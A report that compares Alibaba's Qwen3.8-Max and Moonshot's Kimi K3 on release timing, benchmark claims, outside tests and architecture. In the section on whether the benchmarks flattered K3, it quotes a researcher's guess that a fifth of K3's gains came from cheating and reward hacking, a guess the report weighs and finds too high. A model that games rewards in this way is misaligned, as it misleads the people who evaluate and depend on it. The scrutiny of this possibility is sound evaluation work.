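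In the spring of 2026 Alibaba seemed to be moving further away from open releases. Junyang Lin, the lead researcher on Qwen, resigned in early March. Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, describes Lin as key to the team's open releases since 2024. Willison thought the trigger might have been a reorganisation that put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge, but he had not confirmed this. According to Jordamøn (2026), Alibaba released three closed models within three days around the beginning of April: an image generator, the multimodal Qwen3.5-Omni, and Qwen3.6-Plus, for agentic work. It also began charging for Qwen Code, its command-line programming tool. In May, *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* inferred that Alibaba now cared more about revenue from its best models than about reaching as many users as possible.

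Two months later Alibaba promised to give its best model away. Several writers have offered explanations, all of them inferences from the outside.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks Chinese developers first published their weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, above all from the San Francisco Bay Area, where few people would have found their models otherwise. He treats Alibaba's announcement as a sign that Chinese companies might be becoming more open, even if Qwen3.8-Max turned out weaker than Kimi K3. He also points out that Xi Jinping had endorsed open-source AI at the Shanghai conference that week, but he does not claim that the speech caused Alibaba's decision.

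In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that Alibaba tried selling closed models, found that they "are not good enough to compete for the closed market", and "folded". He doubts that Beijing pushed the company directly. He says he has no inside information and is describing how he would bet.

In *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, Lv (2026) points to Alibaba's Chinese rivals, including DeepSeek, which had shown that cheap, open models could win market share. Alibaba also wanted influence over the software that people would build around AI agents. Lv cites analysts who expect capable open models to make it hard to keep charging high prices for closed ones.

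Lv's account fits the dates best. In May, Qwen3.7-Max was still the highest-scoring Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, so customers who wanted the best Chinese model had a reason to pay Alibaba for it. By mid-July, Lambert ranked it below GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, and Kimi K3, whose weights were due within days. A closed Qwen would have had to compete with both. Mowshowitz's guess is compatible with this, but he cites no sales figures for the closed models, which would be the direct evidence for it.

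Alibaba also had less to lose from openness than a company that sells only models, because Alibaba rents out computers and few customers can run 2.4 trillion parameters on their own. Lambert says in the podcast that he thinks the small Qwen models have been very successful at drawing developers to Alibaba and so to its cloud.

### Was it an answer to Kimi K3?

Alibaba announced its model three days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The Decoder wrote that the preview was "likely partly aimed at disrupting Kimi K3's momentum". It argues that Moonshot was using the wait for K3's weights to turn curious people into paying customers shortly before a planned stock market listing, and that a cheap rival could disrupt this plan. The Next Web cites The Decoder but writes without qualification, "The timing is no accident." Neither article quotes anyone at Alibaba on the motive.

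Alibaba may have timed the preview for the Shanghai conference, where a Chinese company with a new model had good reason to show it regardless of what Moonshot did. Alibaba can't have built the model in response to Moonshot, because training a model of this size takes far longer than three days. At most, it could have brought the announcement forward, cut the price or added the promise of open weights.

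The missing model card suggests some haste, but a developer still training a model has no final scores to publish. Alibaba's motive is also harder to judge because it owns a stake in Moonshot and would have lost money from any damage to Moonshot's listing. Alibaba probably had Kimi K3 in mind when it chose the date and the wording, but this is a guess.

### The July 21 update

Alibaba replaced the preview with a newer version on July 21. Yicai's *阿里千问Qwen3.8-Max-Preview最新版本上线* (2026) quotes Qwen's official account as saying the model had improved again and would do better at front-end work, which covers the parts of a website or app that users see and click. Alibaba gave no numbers. According to IT之家, the company said Qwen3.8 was "still evolving every day", asked users for criticism, and promised a stronger final version with open weights.

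Brand said in the podcast that the developers were updating the preview daily. Over a few days, he had noticed its results improve on the visual tasks that people like to post on X, such as drawings and 3D scenes written as code.

Brand and Lambert explained this differently. Brand suspected a fast feedback loop of the kind that Cursor, a maker of programming software, has described, in which a company keeps adjusting a model based on how people use it. If so, users were helping to train the model, and the discount was partly a payment for their help. Lambert guessed that Alibaba was near the end of its reinforcement learning. In that case, Alibaba could simply have been putting online the latest checkpoint, a copy of the parameters that training software saves regularly, and the training would have gone much the same way without the users. Alibaba's request for criticism is consistent with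 both explanations.

The updates made the preview hard to test. Someone who used "Qwen3.8-Max-Preview" on July 20 and someone who used it on July 22 were using different parameters under the same name. If their results differed, the change in the model might have been the reason. Neither could repeat the earlier test on the same version, because there were no weights to download.

### Early hands-on tests

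At first there was little to go on. Mowshowitz, writing shortly after the preview went online, had seen "zero reports from anyone trying it".

The developer Senko Rašić used Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 for about a week before the weights of either were available, and compared them on two kinds of programming work in *Open-weights AI models have become good enough*. In the first, Qwen, K3, Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol each wrote small games, which readers could play and compare. The second, more serious task was to build a web app from a written specification. Qwen, K3 and Fable 5 produced very similar results, and Sol, acting as a judge, reviewed the code positively. Rašić concluded that the two Chinese models were really capable, but not as good as the best American ones.

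The test is decent evidence that the preview could do ordinary web development, but much weaker evidence of how it ranks against other models. All three models built a satisfactory app, so the task was too easy to separate them, and a harder one might have put them in a different order. A single attempt also depends on luck, because a model can answer the same request well one time and badly the next. The judge was another language model, which may overlook faults that a person would find after a few days of using the app.

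Lambert did not expect Qwen3.8-Max to make as much of an impression as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, because the largest of the earlier Qwen models had usually been less impressive for their size than the small ones.

Alibaba did not release the missing materials during the preview period. *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and a Week That Reset the Open-Weight Frontier*, written thirteen days after the announcement, found no weights, model card, licence or benchmark score, and nothing new from Qwen on Hugging Face since June. Alibaba released the finished model in early August.

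## How did the two companies rank their models against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol?

Moonshot ranked Kimi K3 below both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while Alibaba ranked Qwen3.8-Max below Fable 5 alone. In its launch post, Moonshot wrote that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", naming those two, and that it consistently beat the other models tested: Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Moonshot repeated the ranking eleven days later in the abstract of its technical report.

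In the English post that Feng quotes, Alibaba called its model "comparable to leading frontier AI models, second only to Fable 5". The post did not mention Sol or K3, but its claim implies that Qwen3.8-Max is better than both.

The two rankings can both be true, but only in one order:

Fable 5 > Qwen3.8-Max > GPT-5.6 Sol > Kimi K3

If Sol were better than Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's model would be third at best, behind Fable 5 and Sol. Beating K3 would not show that Qwen3.8-Max also beat Sol, because Moonshot ranked K3 below Sol and Qwen3.8-Max could fall between them. The hardest part of Alibaba's claim to prove was therefore its unstated implication that Qwen3.8-Max was better than OpenAI's model.

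Moonshot's own test results show how much the order of the models varies from one test to the next, but the rankings above assume a single overall order.

### Moonshot's launch table

Moonshot published results on 35 tests, with a score for Sol on all but one. This is a selection:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 (with fallback) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
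| FrontierSWE (programming) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| SWE-Marathon (programming) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 (programming, Moonshot's own) | 72.9 | 76.9 | 64.8 |
| BrowseComp (web searches) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, as a rating) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 81.6 | 81.2 | 83.0 |
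| MMMU-Pro, with Python | 83.4 | 86.5 | 84.6 |

The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* counted about seven first places for K3 and noted that Fable 5 had the most.

| Group of tests | K3 against Fable 5 | K3 against Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 3 wins, 5 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Agentic | 5 wins, 7 losses | 7 wins, 4 losses |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 1 win, 2 losses | 3 losses |
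| Vision | 3 wins, 1 tie, 8 losses | 6 wins, 1 tie, 5 losses |
| All | 12 wins, 1 tie, 22 losses | 19 wins, 1 tie, 14 losses |

Moonshot's table clearly supports its statement that K3 trails Fable 5, but doesn't clearly support its statement that K3 trails Sol. K3 won more tests than it lost against Sol, and its average was about 1.3 points higher on the 32 tests scored out of 100. Counting wins is a crude method because a lead of 0.1 counts as much as a lead of 10, and several rows are the same test with and without Python.

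Moonshot did not explain how it ranked the models overall. It may have given more weight to outside tests such as the Artificial Analysis index, which soon placed K3 slightly behind both American models. It also admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the other two, which benchmark scores might not capture.

"Consistently" is a little too strong a description of K3's lead over the weaker rivals. Opus 4.8 beat K3 on five of the 35 tests. One of these was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which Opus 4.8 scored 49.8 and K3 scored 43.5. GPT-5.5 beat K3 on two tests, and GLM-5.2 did not beat it on any.

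Three of the benchmarks in Moonshot's table are its own, and a company that writes its own tests can choose tasks that suit its model. K3 came second on all three, behind Fable 5 on one and Sol on two. That is some evidence that Moonshot didn't design them to make K3 win, though it still chose which outside benchmarks to include.

### The GPU-kernel test

Moonshot made its boldest comparison with Sol in a separate test, where the models had to speed up GPU kernels. Each model worked alone for up to 24 hours in an identical sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models could measure which parts of a kernel were slow, rewrite the kernel and time the new version.

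The kernels in the four tasks came from Attention Residuals, Kimi Delta Attention and a form of compressed full attention. The models worked on two kinds of chip, Nvidia's H200 and a general-purpose GPU from a manufacturer Moonshot did not name. Moonshot later edited its launch post to replace "H200" with "Hopper GPUs", the family that includes the H200.

According to Moonshot, K3 "performed competitively" with Fable 5 and did substantially better than Opus 4.8, Sol and GPT-5.5. The wording doesn't specify whether K3 or Fable 5 came first, or how the other three ranked.

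Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives some of K3's results from the technical report. K3 cut the running time of the Attention Residuals kernel from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds, making it about 2.5 times as fast. It cut the time for Kimi Delta Attention by 73.6% and for DSA, an attention method from DeepSeek, by 55.1%. Its version of the compressed-attention kernel ran at more than half the chip's theoretical top speed. These gains are large, but how impressive they are depends partly on how well the original kernels were optimised.

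The test somewhat favoured K3, because two of the methods were Moonshot's own and K3's training had included kernel optimisation. The speedups are still real, but Sol might have done better on kernels from another company's model.

The Fable 5 result is also hard to interpret, because the weaker Opus 4.8 may have answered some of the requests. A third party that Moonshot did not name ran that part of the test, and Moonshot warned that the result might include this kind of fallback. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes a safeguard that hands requests about developing frontier language models to an Opus model. Writing faster attention kernels for a model like K3 could plausibly trigger it. Opus 4.8 can't have answered all the requests, because on its own it finished well behind K3, while Fable 5 was roughly level with K3. But it may have answered enough of them to lower Fable 5's result.

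Moonshot also allowed small losses of numerical precision, which most of the models used in at least some runs to gain speed.

### Thinking effort

Moonshot ran K3 at its maximum thinking effort throughout. The American models were also at maximum effort, except GPT-5.5, which ran at "xhigh". This is a reasonable way to find out how good each model can be, but it doesn't show which is best for a given amount of time or money. Settings with the same name may also allow very different amounts of reasoning, since each company defines its own.

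Neurohive reports that on Kimi Code Bench 2.0, K3 at high effort roughly matched Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, for about a third of the price. At maximum effort, K3 was 1.2 points ahead.

More effort does not always improve a model's results. On Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a business, Fable 5 did best at high effort, a setting below maximum. Anthropic had to correct its system card, which had stated that Fable 5 did best at maximum effort.

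### Test software

In agentic tests, a program gives the model its tools, carries out its commands and sends back the results. Moonshot ran most of K3's programming tests in its own program, Kimi Code, and usually tested Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT models in OpenAI's Codex. It copied many other scores from public leaderboards, whose operators had used other programs. A difference between two scores may therefore come partly from the programs used.

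The choice of software seems to have had little effect on K3's scores. K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE with Moonshot's Kimi Code and 67.3 with the leaderboard's own software. On Kimi Code Bench 2.0, it did slightly better with Claude Code, at 73.7, than with Kimi Code. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Moonshot favored its rivals by using each one's best score with any software.

Later research found that the choice of software had larger effects in kernel optimisation. In *JustGoal* (2026), that choice alone changed the speedup by a factor of 1.72 with Opus 4.8 and 1.37 with Fable 5.1, a later version of Anthropic's model. *KernelShift* (2026) tested Sol with three programs. In one set of results, Sol's average speedup was 1.8 with Codex, 2.0 with a simple loop that passed its commands to the computer, and 2.2 with nanobot. The margins of error overlapped, so chance could explain those differences.

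Tool access can also change which model ranks higher. K3 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on MMMU-Pro when neither could run Python, and about three points lower when both could.

### Fallback and refusals

On some tests, Fable 5 was at a disadvantage to K3 because its score included answers that Opus 4.8 gave in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 for this reason. A chart in the article puts Fable 5's rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench at 100%. Moonshot's table shows K3 beating Fable 5 by one point on that benchmark, with Fable 5's score taken from the testing firm Vals AI. If that score came from runs with similar fallback, K3 beat a mixture of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

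On SWE-Marathon, K3 led Fable 5 by seven points. Moonshot later disclosed in the model card that Fable 5 had fallen back to Opus 4.8 on 35% of the tasks. This may have lowered the score, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Opus 4.8 scored 40 on its own, five points more than Fable 5 with fallback. If Opus 4.8 did equally well on the tasks it took over, those tasks contributed 14 of Fable 5's 35 points, and Fable 5 earned the other 21 on the remaining 65% of tasks, a success rate of about 32%. Either Fable 5 was worse than Opus 4.8 on this benchmark, or the tasks Opus 4.8 took over were unusually hard, or changing models partway through lowered the score.

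Refusals by Sol mattered on Kimi Code Bench 2.0, which includes cybersecurity tasks. Sol scored 64.8, less than K3's 72.9 and even less than the older GPT-5.5. According to the model card, Sol's cybersecurity safeguard stepped in on 10 of the 80 tasks. If Sol got no points for those, its average on the remaining 70 was

64.8 × 80 / 70 ≈ 74.1

That is higher than K3's score on the whole set. But in the edited launch post, Moonshot put the share at 10%, or eight tasks, which would give Sol an average of 72.0 on the rest, slightly lower than K3's score. A difference of two tasks is enough to change the order. The calculation is rough because K3 may have done better or worse on the tasks that Sol's safeguard blocked than on the others.

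Scores that aren't corrected for fallback and refusals are a fair guide to what customers are buying, because the safeguards come with the model. They are less useful for judging which company has trained the more capable model.

Some of the scores in the launch table also changed within days. Fable 5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 84.6 to 88.0, which reduced K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3. K3's scores rose on four agentic tests, and it overtook Sol on two of them, Toolathlon and APEX-Agents.

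### What each company gained from its ranking

Alibaba did not publish a comparison with Fable 5 and Sol until August 3, according to Wallstreetcn's *性能与Anthropic Fable 5相当！阿里巴巴发布千问3.8-MAX，2.4万亿个参数，长程自动编程表现出色*. In July, nobody outside Alibaba could tell which tests its ranking was based on, or whether it had compared the preview with Sol. Even good scores might not have settled the ranking. When the finished model entered Arena's tables in August, it placed second only to Fable 5 in one and below K3 in another, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

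Several news outlets put Alibaba's phrase "second only to Fable 5" in their headlines. Hsiao (2026), in *Alibaba pitches Qwen3.8 Max as 'second only to Fable 5'*, saw the comparison with a single American model as a sign of how narrowly leading Chinese developers now measured themselves against the US frontier. The Next Web argued that Alibaba, like Moonshot, was using the attention to gain paying customers before anyone could run the model for free.

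The wording probably helped Alibaba in another way. It implied that Qwen3.8-Max was better than K3 without criticising Moonshot, in which Alibaba owned a stake. It also implied a win over OpenAI without inviting reporters to ask for the scores against Sol. No public evidence shows that Alibaba chose the wording for these reasons.

Moonshot probably gained credibility by not claiming second place. The Decoder found that the first results from Artificial Analysis largely agreed with Moonshot's account. They would not have supported a claim to second place. Moonshot also gave up fairly little, because it could still advertise K3 as the largest open model and the strongest one outside Anthropic and OpenAI.

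Moonshot could still advertise a win over Sol on a test of GPU kernels. Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) quoted that result, with a bracketed note that wrongly attributed Opus 4.8 to OpenAI. Reuters did specify that the claim was about GPU kernels, but a reader who didn't know how narrow the test was could easily have concluded that K3 was better than Sol in general, even though Moonshot had said it wasn't.

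## How did Kimi K3 do in outside tests?

Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and first on Arena's leaderboard for web pages, but it solved fewer than half as many hard mathematics problems as the best American models. Most of these results came out within days of the launch, when testers could reach the model only through Moonshot's overloaded servers.

### Artificial Analysis and Vals AI

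The day after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57. In its comparison of that month's new models, Fable 5 scored 60, GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and Claude Opus 4.8 56. The firm called K3 comparable to Opus 4.8 but behind Sol, though K3 was only one point above Opus 4.8 and two below Sol, and gaps that small don't mean much. K3's lead over earlier open models is clearer. Moonshot's K2.6, from April, had scored 44, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had scored 51.

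The index combined nine benchmarks at the time, and K3's results on them were uneven. It came first on AutomationBench-AA, which tests routine tasks in business software, with a score of 53%. On AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, it answered 46% of the questions correctly, up from 33% for K2.6. But its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer, rose from 39% to 51%. K3 therefore answered about 28% of all questions wrongly (51% of 54%), compared with 26% for K2.6, and declined to answer about 26%, compared with 41%.

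A harder test, AA-Briefcase, gives a model a realistic office assignment, with files to read and a spreadsheet, presentation or design mock-up to produce. In the detailed results Artificial Analysis published on July 21, K3 scored 1,543, behind Fable 5 at 1,574 but ahead of Sol at 1,501 and Opus 4.8 at 1,347. It met 51% of the grading criteria, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for Sol. Its analysis was about as good as Fable 5's, but it presented its work less well, and both Sol and Opus 4.8 did better on that.

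This is probably the most informative single result for K3. Each assignment takes many steps, and the firm keeps them all private, so Moonshot can't have trained the model on them.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) objects to treating the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of general intelligence. Agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of its weight by scaling01's count, and the index doesn't account for each benchmark's difficulty. scaling01 prefers to call it a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems about right.

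Lambert also lists K3 as second on the composite index of Vals AI, a firm that tests models on professional work such as finance, law and programming. He doesn't give the scores, so the rank adds little beyond showing that a second firm placed K3 near the top.

### First place on Arena's front-end board

K3's most widely cited result came from Arena's board for front-end code, where people vote on web pages and small apps. K3 scored 1,679, ahead of Fable 5 at 1,631 and Sol at 1,618, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. K3 was the first Chinese model to lead this board. Axios reported that K3 tied with Sol on Arena's broader text board, ahead of the standard version of Opus 4.8.

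With a lead of 48 points, K3's expected share of the wins against Fable 5 is

1 / (1 + 10^(−48/400)) ≈ 0.57

Voters would choose K3's page over Fable 5's about 57% of the time. K3's 61-point lead over Sol means they would choose its page over Sol's 59% of the time. That is a wide margin for this board, but someone who compared K3 and Fable 5 three times would still have about a 40% chance of preferring Fable 5 at least twice.

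The board also provides little evidence of how models handle long or unfamiliar tasks. Visitors look at a page, click a few things and vote. Nobody has to add features to the code a month later, and visitors will usually miss a fault that appears only after twenty minutes of use. They also tend to ask for things that developers have built many times before, and the models' training data includes many examples of these. A model can therefore do very well by producing attractive versions of familiar designs.

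In one of the most admired K3 demonstrations, Max Weinbach, who posts about technology, asked a group of K3 agents to recreate Apple's macOS in a web browser. The agents worked for more than three hours and used 60% of Weinbach's monthly allowance, and Weinbach reported that every app worked. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, replied that Kimi was very good at a lot of things, "including making copies of pleasing UI", but had not actually built macOS. Mowshowitz quotes both in his review of K3.

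### Hard mathematics and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Moonshot's 35 launch benchmarks included no serious mathematics test, as scaling01 pointed out. The research organisation Epoch AI soon tested K3 on its FrontierMath benchmark. K3 solved about 39% of the expert-level problems in Tier 4. Some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%, The Decoder reported. K3 also did worse on FrontierMath than OpenAI's seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

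A gap of 50 percentage points is hard to reconcile with a gap of two or three points on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI publishes another composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, which tries to put very different benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI fits a curve to each benchmark that gives the score to expect from a model of a given capability. In its simplest form, the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

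C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope a measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The software fits C, D and a to all the known scores at once, so a model can get a rating without taking every test.

Under this formula, easy benchmarks can hide a large difference between models. If a is 0.2, two models with capabilities of 155.5 and 161 would score 75% and 90% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, but 99.4% and 99.8% on one with a difficulty of 130.

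scaling01 calculated an ECI of 155.5 for K3 from the first scores available. The table shows this alongside Epoch AI's own figures for other models.

| Model | ECI | Uncertainty range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 156.4–165.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 154.6–165.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.3 | 153.5–163.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 152.3–163.1 |
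| Kimi K3 (scaling01's estimate) | 155.5 | 153.9–158.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 150.8–160.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 148.6–158.0 |

Mowshowitz cites another preliminary, unofficial estimate that put K3 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The two estimates agree closely, though they probably share much of their data. In both, K3 was the best Chinese model but clearly below Opus 4.8, which it had narrowly beaten on the Artificial Analysis index.

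scaling01 also tried to predict K3's ECI from its Artificial Analysis score, using the relationship between the two indexes for earlier models. The prediction was 158.3, almost three points above the figure that came out of the benchmarks themselves. So K3 did somewhat better on Artificial Analysis' tests than its other results would suggest. This is weak evidence, because the 80% interval around the prediction ran from 154.5 to 162.0.

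The lower figure is also biased. scaling01 had about ten benchmarks to work with, including two parts of FrontierMath, problems from a school mathematics competition, and chess puzzles. K3 is weak in mathematics, so this selection lowers its rating, much as a selection full of office tasks raises it. The ECI also uses one number to describe a model's capability. This works well for most models but less well for K3, which rivals Fable 5 at office assignments but loses to GPT-5.2 Pro at mathematics.

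### Tests by users

The most careful comparisons by individual users came from Lech Mazur, who maintains several benchmarks. In Mazur's Debate Benchmark, two models argue over several rounds, then swap sides and debate the same topic again, so neither benefits from having the easier case. A panel of three language models picks the winner, and it may reward a style of argument that people would find less convincing. K3 came second, behind Fable 5, which had not lost a pairing. K3 came third on Mazur's extended version of Connections, the *New York Times* word puzzle, with 95.8.

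K3 did less well in smaller tests. The developer Tushit put K3, two Claude models and a Grok model through a private set of web-interface tasks. All four usually succeeded, but K3 was the slowest and Grok did best. The programmer Petr Baudis gave K3 two tasks that Fable 5 had already done on a separate copy of the same code. He said K3 did an "ok-ish job, but with serious deficiencies compared to Fable", though he thought a review by Sol would make up the difference. Echo Nolan gave three models a difficult machine-learning design problem. Fable 5 found a simple solution and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found a complicated one, and both worked. K3's solution was complicated and didn't work.

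Each of these is a very small sample, but they fit a pattern in which K3 keeps up on ordinary work and falls behind on harder problems. Senko Rašić's comparison of the web apps that K3, Qwen and Fable 5 built from the same specification also fits, since all three models could handle that task.

Apart from such comparisons, many people shared impressions of K3, and they disagreed. Theo Browne, who makes videos about programming, thought K3 was far ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 at 3D graphics in the browser. Daniel Mulec found that K3 got only 70% to 90% of the way to what he wanted on every request. Others liked talking to it but saw little reason to use it for code. Many people could not get an answer from K3 at all in the first days, so the reports came mostly from paying users and people willing to wait.

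The best-supported complaint about K3 is that it was slow. On AA-Briefcase it took an average of 56.4 minutes per assignment, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. It needed 83 rounds of action, compared with 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for Sol, and wrote 120,000 tokens, nearly three times as many as K2.6. Artificial Analysis also blamed Moonshot's slow API.

K3's heavy token use showed up mainly on long assignments, the kind of work Moonshot had trained it for. Over the whole Intelligence Index, K3 used 132 million output tokens, about a fifth fewer than K2.6.

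### Did the benchmarks flatter K3?

Mollick complained that people were drawing quick conclusions from "fairly saturated benchmarks" and vote-based ratings instead of trying K3 on very hard problems. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the maximum, so their scores no longer show which is better. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had since joined OpenAI, similarly said that people with really hard problems could sense a difference at the frontier that public benchmarks no longer measured. In his limited use of K3 for programming, it seemed about as good as the best public models from the first quarter of 2026.

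Mowshowitz expected K3 to do modestly worse in practice than its scores suggested. He argued that benchmarks favour fairly shallow tasks and leave out many things that matter in use, and that a developer that concentrates on what they measure will look better than it is. Moonshot had also run every test at maximum effort. Mowshowitz didn't accuse Moonshot of training on the test questions, though. He thought there was a limit to how far K3 could fall short of its scores, and he took them as proof that the model was "for real".

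The researcher Gavin Leech went further and guessed at what lay behind K3's unusually large benchmark gains:

| Source of the gains | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Tuning the model to benchmarks | 25% |
| Tuning it to common uses, and learning that transfers poorly | 20% |
| Cheating and reward hacking (earning the reward without really doing the task) | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| New techniques | 10% |
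| Real improvement on unfamiliar problems | 10% |

Leech gave no measurements to support any of this. The figure for cheating is especially hard to check, and Mowshowitz called cheating a real possibility but hard to assess.

Lambert took the opposite view, calling K3 "a true frontier model". He based his view on K3's high places in several outside rankings, and thought Moonshot had got there by steadily scaling up known methods, with better data, architecture and training tasks. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon argued that benchmarks have become harder to game because people build them more carefully and many companies now keep private tests. Of the users Mowshowitz quotes, Eleanor Berger was the most positive, calling K3 the first Chinese or open model that "feels like it belongs where the benchmarks place it". Mowshowitz remarked that almost everyone else disagreed.

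Roon, who worked for a competitor and had no commercial reason to praise K3, considered it at least on par with the public frontier models. But he expected people to find it somewhat less useful in practice than they would guess from the numbers.

The private tests are evidence against the simpler form of the accusation, that Moonshot merely prepared K3 for well-known benchmarks. If it had, K3 should have ranked lower on AA-Briefcase, where it came second. K3 also did well in some specialised fields. On KernelBench, which measures how well a model speeds up GPU programs, scaling01 places K3 at the frontier with Fable 5, which supports Moonshot's claim from its own kernel test. On GeneBench-Pro, an OpenAI benchmark of judgement in computational biology, K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 refused most of the requests in that test, so its score would not have been a useful comparison.

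The legal results need more caution. K3 led by a wide margin on Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, when the score counted only tasks on which a model met every criterion. When the score counted each criterion separately, K3 led by only 94.6% to 93.6%. All-or-nothing scoring magnifies small differences. If each task had 20 independent criteria, models with those rates would meet every criterion on about 33% and 27% of tasks.

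But the mathematics results suggest that K3's third place overstates its general ability. K3 scored 39% where the leaders scored almost 90%, a gap too large for a model nearly as capable as Sol across the board. Most likely, K3's scores in programming and office work reflected real skill, because Moonshot had trained it heavily in both, but that skill carried over to other hard problems less well than it did in the American models. If so, Lambert was right that the achievement was real, and Mollick and Mowshowitz were right that the popular rankings made it look broader than it was. Leech's estimate that almost half of the achievement came from benchmark tuning and cheating seems too high, given the private tests.

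### Results after the weights came out

When Moonshot published the weights on July 27, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* described the model as close to Fable 5 and Sol on popular benchmarks but far behind the frontier in mathematics and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity finding came from British government testers working with CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing. They also found K3 stronger than GLM-5.2 on the same tasks. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* concluded that K3 had beaten every other open-weight model in independent tests of intelligence, agentic work and coding.

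Artificial Analysis later moved to a harder version of its index, which lowered both models' scores, and K3 stayed behind Sol. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* gave Sol 47 and K3 44, both at maximum effort. Sol also scored 44 at its second-highest effort setting.

The same comparison weakens the argument that running K3 at maximum effort inflated its score, because Sol gained nearly as much from maximum effort. At low effort, K3 scored 30, a drop of 14 points, and Sol scored 34, a drop of 13. This is only a rough check, since each company defines its own effort settings.

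K3 also remained slow, producing 36 tokens per second in September compared with 65 for Sol. At 36 tokens per second, writing the 120,000 tokens of an average AA-Briefcase assignment takes about 56 minutes, almost exactly the time Artificial Analysis measured in July. Launch-week crowding therefore probably wasn't the main reason K3 took so long to finish its work, though it may have made the model harder to reach.

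By November, Artificial Analysis had marked K3 as deprecated. It was testing the model less often and recommended its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the newest version of the index, K3 scored 17 at low effort, below the median of 23 for large open-weight models.

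## Did the finished Qwen3.8-Max bear out the preview's claim?

The finished Qwen3.8-Max ranked second to Fable 5 on Arena's leaderboard for images, but it was not the second-best model overall. Other August 2026 rankings had several models ahead of it, and which ones depended on the test.

### From launch to downloadable weights

Alibaba launched the model on August 3. Alibaba (2026) said it has 2.4 trillion parameters, uses 95 billion of them (4.0%) for each token, and has a context window of up to a million tokens. Developers could use it immediately through Alibaba's cloud, and the company promised to release the weights the following week. AsiaOne's *Alibaba unveils its most capable AI model to date* (2026) mistakenly reported that the model itself would come out a week later.

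Alibaba released the weights late on August 12, Beijing time. 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) reported early the next morning that ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models, had just announced them, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* gives the same date. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the release a few days too early, saying it came within a week of the launch. The release met Alibaba's own deadline and came 16 days after Moonshot published K3's weights.

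The downloadable model can do less than the one Alibaba sells. According to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, the download handles only text and always reasons before it answers. Its standard context window is 262,144 tokens, which users can extend to about a million. Alibaba's paid service also accepts images and video, can skip the reasoning, and includes built-in tools. The download therefore lacked the image skills behind the model's best rankings.

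### Architecture and training

The model card describes a design very close to K3's. Of Qwen3.8-Max's 92 layers, 69 use Gated DeltaNet, the older method that Moonshot refined into Kimi Delta Attention, and 23 use full attention. K3 has 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 24 full attention layers. *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article by Tencent's technology news desk published on 华尔街见闻, concludes that the designs of the largest Chinese models are converging. It also notes that Qwen3.8 seems to keep the ordinary running total between layers, without anything like K3's Attention Residuals.

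Qwen3.8 needs more memory than K3 for long texts. In each full-attention layer, its 64 query heads share four keys and four values per token, each made up of 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, that takes 4,096 bytes per token, compared with 1,152 for K3's compressed lists. Over 23 layers and a million tokens, this comes to 94 gigabytes, while K3 needs about 28.

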